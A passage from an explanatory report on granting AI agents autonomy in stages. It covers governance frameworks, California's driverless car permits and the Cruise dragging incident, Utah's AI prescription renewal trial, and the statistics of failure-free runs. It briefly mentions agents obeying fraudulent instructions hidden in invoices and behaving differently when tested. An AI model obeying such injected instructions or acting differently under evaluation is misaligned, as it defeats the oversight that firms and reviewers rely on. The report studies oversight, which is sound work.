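People who favour conditional promotion reply that an agent can earn more freedom and still remain under control. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from an agent that only advises to one that works largely alone. Promotion depends on demonstrated reliability. Even at the highest stage, the agent works within set policies, keeps records and refers some decisions to a person. The paper illustrates the scheme with an email agent but does not test it.

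The two positions are more similar than they sound, because Cheng's final stage would not count as full autonomy under Mitchell's definition. Feng and colleagues go a little further and think level 5 might be justified in a closed environment, or where human involvement would worsen the results, though they expect its risks to outweigh its benefits in most cases.

Neither side has measured whether its approach reduces harm. The experiments on approval weaken the case for relying on a person who clicks "approve", but they do not show that an agent is safe without one. How well a person can check a decision depends largely on the information available. In 1980, people could compare separate warning systems, whereas a clerk reviewing a payment request may have only the agent's own description. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case for limits that do not rely on anyone's attention, such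 as a login that cannot make payments.

### Do any rules require stages?

No general rule or standard adopted in 2026 appears to require AI agents to pass through stages. Cheng and colleagues examined the main existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, the risk framework from the American standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. These cover areas such as risk management and human oversight, but do not prescribe how to supervise an agent as its autonomy increases. Weber and Taneja describe Singapore's 2026 framework, which is specifically for AI agents, as similarly high-level. Both teams are promoting their own schemes, so they have a reason to emphasise the gap. Some regulators do grant permission in stages for particular uses, such as driverless cars and AI prescribing.

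Anthropic advises governments to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary, rather than require human approval of every action. It expects such a requirement to slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The experiments support the advice against requiring approval, since people can approve actions without really checking them. But a regulator can easily confirm that a product has an approval step, and would find it much harder to establish that someone is ready to intervene.

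## What happened when driverless cars and an AI prescriber were given permission in stages?

A rare collision revealed the fault that ended Cruise's driverless taxi service, which California's staged permits had not caught. The regulator learned part of what had happened from another government agency. Waymo went through the same stages and has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In Utah, an AI system that renews prescriptions was still in its first stage after seven months, with doctors checking every renewal. Neither the cars nor the prescriber had a comparison group that skipped the stages, so these cases can't show that the stages reduced harm.

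### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides. The DMV's current rules date from 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

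The DMV requires manufacturers to test first with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel ready to take over, and then without one, before they can offer a driverless service to the public. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that each testing stage must include at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

| Stage | Who is at the wheel | Test miles needed first, cars | Test miles needed first, heavy vehicles |
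|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A driver ready to take over | None | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless public service | Nobody | Another 50,000 | Another 500,000 |

A car needs 100,000 miles in total before it can carry the public without a driver. A heavy vehicle needs a million miles, at least 200,000 of them in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The old rules did not allow permits for vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

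The mileage minimum is much like a learner driver's logged hours. It guarantees some experience, but 50,000 miles is only about four years' driving for a typical American, and a company could drive most of them on easy streets. Manufacturers must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. How strictly the DMV examines that argument probably matters more than the mileage.

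The DMV can revoke a permit if it finds an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk" of injury or death, though Covington points out that the rules do not define the latter. Manufacturers also need a modified permit when they make certain changes, so the original approval does not automatically cover an altered vehicle. Feng and colleagues want something similar for AI agents.

### How Cruise advanced and lost its permits

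Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got its permits before California had mileage minimums. The DMV let it test without a driver in October 2020 and offer driverless rides to the public from September 2021. At first Cruise could offer these rides only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. Teenagers with a new licence are often barred from driving at those hours, but Cruise benefited from the emptier streets.

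In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise charge for driverless rides. On 10 August 2023, it allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for them throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews.

A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. This was a partial demotion, since Cruise had to run fewer cars but they could still do everything they had done before.

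A collision on the night of 2 October 2023 ended the service. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, because it clears the road. The car could not reliably recognise that this was a different kind of crash.

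On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. The department's main reasons were that it considered the cars unsafe for the public and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the collision ended when the car first stopped. The department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. It also found that nobody had described the dragging aloud. The firm did not conclude that Cruise had intended to mislead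 regulators.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency NHTSA for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

### What exposed the fault?

An outside event, the crash, exposed the fault in Cruise's car. Cruise had already driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, so the 2026 mileage minimum would have made no difference. The reporting duty worked badly because it relied on the company's own account, which the DMV could correct only because a second agency knew more. The permits still helped after the crash because they let the DMV quickly take the cars off the road.

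Testing with a safety driver was unlikely to reveal this fault, because a driver whose car has just hit someone will normally take control, and nobody finds out what the car would have done next. Parents who tell a learner when to brake similarly hide the learner's weaknesses. A company can rehearse collisions on a test track or in simulation, but someone first has to think of testing what the car does when a pedestrian is trapped under it.

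### Waymo's record after the same stages

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018. It then moved to public service more cautiously than Cruise. When the DMV approved both companies for public service in September 2021, Waymo's approval was for cars with a safety driver. Waymo has charged for driverless rides in San Francisco since the CPUC's August 2023 decision.

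Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed Waymo's crashes in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo cars drove those miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

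| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% fewer |

The researchers all worked for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. But NHTSA requires companies to report these crashes and publishes the reports, so outsiders can check the counts. The crash figures for human drivers are less certain, because people do not report every crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

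That uncertainty can't easily explain differences this large, at least for injuries in general. The figure for serious injuries is based on only a handful of Waymo crashes. The study can't measure deaths separately because, at the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

Insurance data show a similar pattern. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They estimated that human drivers would have had 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. The study was not independent either, although an insurer has good reason to want accurate figures.

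A fleet of driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo then recalled its software to correct the fault. The district noticed the problem during ordinary service, long after Waymo had finished its early testing.

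Waymo's results are strong evidence that its cars now cause fewer injuries than human drivers. They are much weaker evidence that California's staged permits work, partly because many of the miles were in Arizona and Texas. Cruise passed through the same three stages, and the DMV later considered its cars unsafe, so the permits did not separate Cruise from Waymo, which had the better record.

### How many renewals did Utah's doctors have to check?

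Doctronic is an American company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions for people in Utah. Normally only licensed professionals can do this, but a state law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive rules for a limited trial. The state and the company signed a trial agreement in October 2025, and the service began in January 2026. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

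A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It approves the renewal if the answers fit its clinical guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

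The stages appear in the company's proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). (It still has "draft" in its title, but all the parties signed it.)

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches a pharmacy |
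| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Some descriptions of the scheme give a stricter rule than the signed agreement does. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement counts 250 patients across all the drugs and sets no number for each class.

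The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 reviews per class would require at least 2,250. The actual rule spreads 250 patients over about 190 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug, doctors would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug, and probably none for some of the less common ones. A hospital that entrusts residents with one activity at a time would not accept a good record with allergy tablets as evidence that a resident can manage blood thinners.

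In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials write that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase 1 before phase 2 begins, and must be safe in both before phase 3, so reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself. The agreement lists measures to track, including how often doctors agree with the system, but neither it nor the officials' letter specifies the results needed to advance. The decision is therefore a judgement, as it is for most residents.

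It is also unclear how strict phase 2 will be. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The state can amend the proposal in writing, so the plan may have changed, or the article may give the figure for phase 3 by mistake.

### What the system may not prescribe

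Doctronic can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list. It cannot start a new treatment or change an existing one. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May.

However, the list does contain some drugs for which test results matter. The memo itself mentions that a kidney test is relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug that Doctronic may renew. It also proposes tighter rules for several others:

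- Flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, would come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on clopidogrel, which prevents clots, would answer questions about bleeding before every renewal. They would get 30 days' supply at first and see a doctor at about day 90.
- The system could not renew short courses of steroids such as prednisone.
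- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test and a doctor's visit at day 90.

The proposals divide one broad permission into smaller ones with different conditions, as EPAs do. They came from public criticism by members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards and from consultation with clinical experts. The memo does not attribute them to anything doctors found while checking renewals in phase 1. With so few patients per drug, phase 1 could easily have missed a rare danger that a pharmacist would recognise from the list alone.

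Another concern is that the Surescripts data available to the system shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not blood pressure readings, test results or a doctor's notes. The memo acknowledges that the missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic renews prescriptions for.

The office nevertheless recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment. It estimates that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude many of those who would benefit most. It also notes that pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills without seeing a full record. The office accepts in its memo that this comparison has limits, because a local pharmacist speaks to the patient face to face and may know them.

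### What the first results show

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. When doctors disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the possible harm as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

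In May the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare describe. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time.

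Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 renewals, and the first doctor accepted about 66 of them. A second doctor accepted another 4, which left about 2 that neither doctor accepted on the information available. Because the second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, so the first doctor's rate of 91 per cent is the fairer figure to use.

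All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. The doctors could also agree with the system on an unsafe renewal, because they relied on the information it had gathered, which would not include an important symptom that the patient had not mentioned. None of the published results track whether renewals harmed patients.

Doctors thought the system was overcautious in 31 per cent of the clinical cases it had declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This may help patients, but reviews of the earlier version would be weaker evidence about the new one. The agreement defines its phases by number of patients and doesn't require the count to restart after an update. California's requirement for a modified permit is stricter in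 this respect.

The evidence Doctronic offered before the trial was also indirect. Its proposal cites a study of 500 online urgent-care appointments, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months. Two of the company's founders also co-wrote the study.

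### The dispute with the medical board

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. The board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and objected that the state had not consulted it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's head said he and his colleagues had heard about the programme from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

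State officials refused the next day, saying that practising doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer to fears about phase 1, but the board's objection is mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also opposes letting the system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

Seven months after the launch, the system was still in phase 1, and the state had set up a joint working group with the board. Perrone reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October the state added three more AI prescribing trials, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's agreement still rules out first prescriptions.

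The state also found that Doctronic's terms of service tried to rule out liability for malpractice and cap damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposes removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the trial. A company that has to pay for its system's mistakes has more reason to delay the next phase until the system is ready.

### Would skipping the stages have caused more harm?

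Nobody knows what effect the stages had, because California applied them to every driverless car company in its scheme and Utah applied them to every patient in its AI prescribing scheme. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, which helps to decide whether the cars should be on the road. To judge the stages, they would have needed to compare Waymo's cars with similar driverless cars that went straight into public service.

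Comparing states would mostly test whether the law needs to require stages that companies choose for themselves. Texas, for instance, let driverless lorries develop while California still barred them, but companies in states with looser rules have generally tested with safety drivers first anyway.

Phase 1 in Utah provides a little more information because it records which renewals the doctors stopped. Without the doctors, the 2 renewals in every 100 requests that neither of them accepted would presumably have gone to a pharmacy. Stopping these renewals may have protected some patients from harm, but the delay may have left others without a drug they needed. The state could learn more in phase 2 by randomly choosing whether a doctor checks each renewal before or after it goes to the pharmacy, then comparing what happens to the patients.

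## How much error-free work justifies more autonomy?

How much error-free work is enough depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much work the agent will do next. A clean run of 250 tasks rules out only failure rates above about 1.2 per cent, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. A firm can collect that evidence as it goes, without supervising all 30,000 tasks, and keep the number of failures small if each new stage is no larger than all the earlier work combined.

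### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a proportion p of its tasks, its chance of completing n tasks in a row without failing is (1 − p)^n. An invoice agent that got 5 per cent of payments wrong would have about 3 chances in a million of getting 250 right in a row, so a clean run of 250 practically rules that rate out. An agent with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would complete such a run 78 per cent of the time, so we learn little from the run about whether the rate is 0.1 per cent or even lower.

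The conventional dividing line is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

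| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

(The first two rows use the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for short runs.)

These figures are upper limits, so an agent with 250 clean tasks may fail far less often than 1.2 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent cut-off means that an agent exactly at the limit would produce a clean run only one time in 20. It does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit, because that chance would depend on what the firm knew about the agent beforehand.

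Short error-free runs are therefore weak grounds for giving an agent more autonomy. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time could pass. They acknowledge that their own company's software still uses ten as its default. Amazon's trust score covers an agent's last 50 actions, and even an agent with a perfect 50 could have a failure rate of 5.8 per cent.

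### What one failure changes

If the agent has failed once, the limit is the rate at which one failure or none would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

For long runs, this gives a limit of about 4.74/n. One failure in 250 tasks raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent, and the agent needs about 145 more error-free tasks to bring it back to 1.2 per cent. A second failure in the same 250 tasks would raise it to 2.5 per cent.

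Resetting the count to zero after a failure instead, and waiting for a new clean run of 250, is much too lenient because it ignores the earlier failures. An agent that fails once in every 100 tasks has only an 8 per cent chance of completing a given 250 without a failure. But if it can keep trying, it will produce a clean run after about 1,100 tasks on average, with about 11 failures along the way. Learner drivers who can keep retaking a test can likewise pass by luck.

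Starting a new count of error-free work makes more sense if the firm has found and fixed the cause of the failure, but the firm then has to treat the agent as a new system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 585,000. Firms should therefore expect some failures and decide in advance how to respond to them.

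### Doubling the work at each stage

After n tasks without an error, the highest failure rate not ruled out is about 3/n. If the next stage also contains n tasks, an agent failing at that rate would average about three failures during the stage, however large n is.

| Clean tasks so far | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Tasks in the next stage | Expected failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
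| 250 | 1.2% | 250 | 3 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 500 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 4,000 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 0.038% | 8,000 | 3 |
| 16,000 | 0.019% | 16,000 | 3 |
| 32,000 | 0.009% | | |

Seven doublings take the agent from 250 clean tasks to 32,000, enough to rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If the firm had allowed the other 31,750 tasks in a single stage, it could have expected about 380 failures at the 1.2 per cent limit.

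If the firm reviews the work at the end of each stage and withdraws the agent's permission after any failure, total failures will average far fewer than three per stage. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would cause an average of about 1.2 failures before losing its permission or completing the scheme. If the firm reviewed the 31,750 tasks only at the end, the average would be about 25. Both figures allow for the 22 per cent chance that the agent fails in its first 250 tasks and never leaves supervision. With doubling and a review after each stage, the average stays below about 1.5 whatever the agent's true failure rate.

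Expanding an agent's work in stages protects the firm even if the agent never improves. An unreliable agent usually fails while the stages are still small, so only a reliable one is likely to reach the large ones. In driver-licensing terms, the stages limit exposure while the firm screens the agent. The firm loses this protection if it keeps expanding after a failure, or if it learns of failures only after starting the next stage.

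### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini studied the limits of testing because safety rules required some computer systems to have extremely low failure rates. For civil aircraft, the limit was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

They used Bayesian inference, which starts with what someone believes about a system and updates that belief as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a system runs for a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is:

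t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is 1/2, so a system that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure. On the same assumption, an agent with 250 clean tasks would have 1 chance in 128 of completing all seven doublings without a failure. An observer who wanted an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first have to see a billion, about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

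Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less as the software improves, because testers usually find the common faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which the total running time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

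Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test reliably detects software failures. They also reject the idea that their earlier paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

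In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do this. If the fleet's death rate were about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same cars would need about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before the public used them.

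The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in about 14 years. Replying in the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) said that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow large-scale use at all. A fleet of 100,000 cars would provide the evidence much sooner, but would expose the public to the risk being measured. The 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo's study are only about a fifth of 275 million.

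An invoice agent is easier to test because a large firm might make 30,000 payments in a few weeks. That is enough to learn about common errors, but not about failures as rare as fatal crashes.

### Building confidence from past safe operation

Regulators approve new aircraft types after far fewer flights than those types will make in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that, to justify approval, flight tests and careful design need to provide enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failures occur in those months, that record helps to justify flying a larger fleet for the next six.

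*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method for calculating how large each step can be. The method starts with how confident the assessor is, before the system operates, that it has no dangerous design faults. It then makes a worst-case assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, and calculates how much further operation is likely to be free of mishaps.

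| Next stage, relative to all past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as large | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Half as large | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equally large (doubling) | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as large | 84% | 92% | 98% |

To see where the 82 per cent figure for doubling comes from, imagine 100 systems that look equally good beforehand, 82 of which have no dangerous faults. In the worst case, each of the other 18 has about a 48 per cent chance of getting through a stage without a mishap. About 8.6 of the faulty systems would get through the first stage, and 4.1 would also get through the second. Of the 90.6 systems that start the second stage, 86.1, or 95 per cent, would therefore complete it safely.

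Doubling is thus not always cautious. It suits a firm that can tolerate a few wrong payments, since the rule of three allows for about three failures in a stage. A firm that cannot accept a single failure needs either strong evidence before it starts or much smaller steps. With only 50 per cent prior confidence, it could expand by a fifth at a time and have a 95 per cent chance of no failures in the next stage.

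Stages should also be measured in tasks rather than months. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, permission to operate five times as much as it already has would last only 1.45 times as long as the past period. A firm that keeps adding copies of an agent would likewise finish each stage sooner than if the number of copies stayed fixed.

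The prior confidence is the weakest part of the method. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly safety assessments can go wrong. Even a small doubt about an official estimate can affect the overall risk more than the estimate itself. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a system with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the claim is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability of failure is about 1 in 1,000.

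The basic method also assumes that the system may be free of dangerous faults, so a single mishap destroys all confidence in it. Bishop and colleagues think this assumption could suit simple vehicles, such as a self-moving crane, in controlled places like a factory. For a complex car on public roads, they suggest starting with confidence that the failure rate is very low rather than zero. An AI agent that does varied work is probably more like the car.

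How much error-free work is needed after a failure depends partly on how detailed the records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied a car's safety monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. In one example, restoring confidence took about a thousand times as much further failure-free operation when the analysis separated the two kinds of failure as when it combined them. With weaker prior evidence, no amount was enough. A firm should therefore record what went wrong as well as how often.

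### When the limit misleads

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent, the system does not change, the mix of work stays the same, and someone notices every failure. All four assumptions could easily fail for an invoice agent.

Suppose the agent makes 25 payments a day and gets all of them wrong on days when its exchange-rate data is out of date. Its 250 clean payments then count as only ten clean days, so up to 25.9 per cent of days could still be bad. Copies of an agent that share a fault create the same problem. Salako and Muhammad found that, if there is any doubt about independence, confidence based on worst-case assumptions can eventually fall as a clean run gets longer, because a long run may only mean that conditions have stayed easy.

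A clean record also describes only the version of the system that produced it. If the supplier replaces the agent's model after 250 clean payments and the new version makes one error in every 50 payments, the next 250 will contain five errors on average, even though the old record suggested no more than three. Bishop and colleagues would still count earlier experience given convincing evidence that a change had not reduced safety.

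An agent's error-free record may not last if its work changes, even if the agent itself doesn't. An agent that never makes mistakes with domestic invoices but gets one in five foreign invoices wrong could have a perfect record until the firm takes on overseas suppliers. If foreign invoices then make up a tenth of its work, its error rate will be 2 per cent. For the same reason, Utah's 250 patients can't show that a system is safe for each of about 190 drugs.

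Evidence from earlier conditions may still have some value in new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has worked safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. Although the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer.

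An agent can look reliable because reviewers missed its failures. If reviewers notice a proportion d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/(dn). Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If a clerk caught an invoice agent's errors at that rate, the true error rate could be as high as 8.8 per cent after 250 apparently clean payments. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero.

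The firm also has to wait long enough for failures to be discovered. A supplier may not report a missing payment for a month, so yesterday's payments should not yet count as error-free. Errors that a clerk corrects before the money leaves should count as failures, because they would have gone through without the clerk.

### Weighting errors by severity

An error count gives a misspelt reference the same weight as a payment to a fraudster. Suppose two agents each make 10,000 payments. One makes 100 errors that cost £20 each to correct, and the other makes one error, which sends £50,000 to a fraudster. The second agent's error rate is 100 times lower, but its one error costs 25 times as much as the first agent's 100 errors combined. At that error rate, the second agent would have a 97.5 per cent chance of completing its first 250 payments without a mistake.

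Multiplying each error by its cost helps to compare errors that have already happened, but a disaster that has not happened yet adds nothing to the total. The firm can instead combine the rule of three with the largest loss that one failure could cause. If that loss is L and the next stage has m tasks, the expected loss at the limit is:

3 × m × L / n

After 250 clean payments, with up to £50,000 at risk each time, the expected loss over the next 250 would be £150,000. Payment software that blocked anything over £500 would cut the expected loss to £1,500. Without that limit, the firm would need 25,000 clean payments before allowing the next 250 to get the same reduction. When the firm later doubles the limit, it can keep the expected loss the same by halving the number of payments in the next stage.

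Less serious failures can give earlier warning because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock give American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that crashes might therefore be the better measure. About a million miles without a crash would show that a driverless car crashes no more often than human drivers, and seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from being fatal.

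Minor failures help predict serious ones only if the two have similar causes. When the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, most of the danger came from what it did after the collision, which a count of crashes would not show. Similarly, an invoice agent's spelling mistakes may be unrelated to whether it would obey fraudulent instructions hidden in an invoice.

For some actions, no realistic number of error-free tasks would justify more autonomy. Taneja and Weber's software divides an agent's actions into 33 classes and never lets 13 of them run without approval, however good the agent's record. The 13 include reading stored credentials and deleting a code repository.

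## How do AI agents differ from human learners?

Most AI agents don't get better at their work just by doing it. Their behaviour can change overnight when the supplier replaces the model, and a fault in one copy is usually present in all of them. They may also behave differently when tested. But a firm can test an agent thousands of times, replay a case exactly and go back to an earlier version, which no hospital can do with a resident.

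### How an agent can improve

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer sets them during training, and in most products they stay fixed while customers use the model. If an invoice agent with fixed weights gets 1 per cent of payments wrong in its first month, it will probably get about 1 per cent wrong in its sixth month, as long as the work stays the same. By contrast, new drivers in Nova Scotia crashed a third less often after five months of driving alone.

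An agent can still improve if its software stores information from earlier work. Suppose a clerk corrects one of the agent's payments because a Swiss supplier bills in francs. The software can save a note and add it to the agent's input whenever that supplier sends a bill. The agent should then get those bills right, but the note won't help when a new Danish supplier bills in kroner. A person who had made the first mistake would probably start checking the currency on every foreign bill. The agent might do so too, but only if someone, or the agent itself, wrote a more general note.

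Stored material can make a large difference, as it did in Weber and Taneja's pilot, but the gain there came from organising a professional's materials in advance, not from months of practice.

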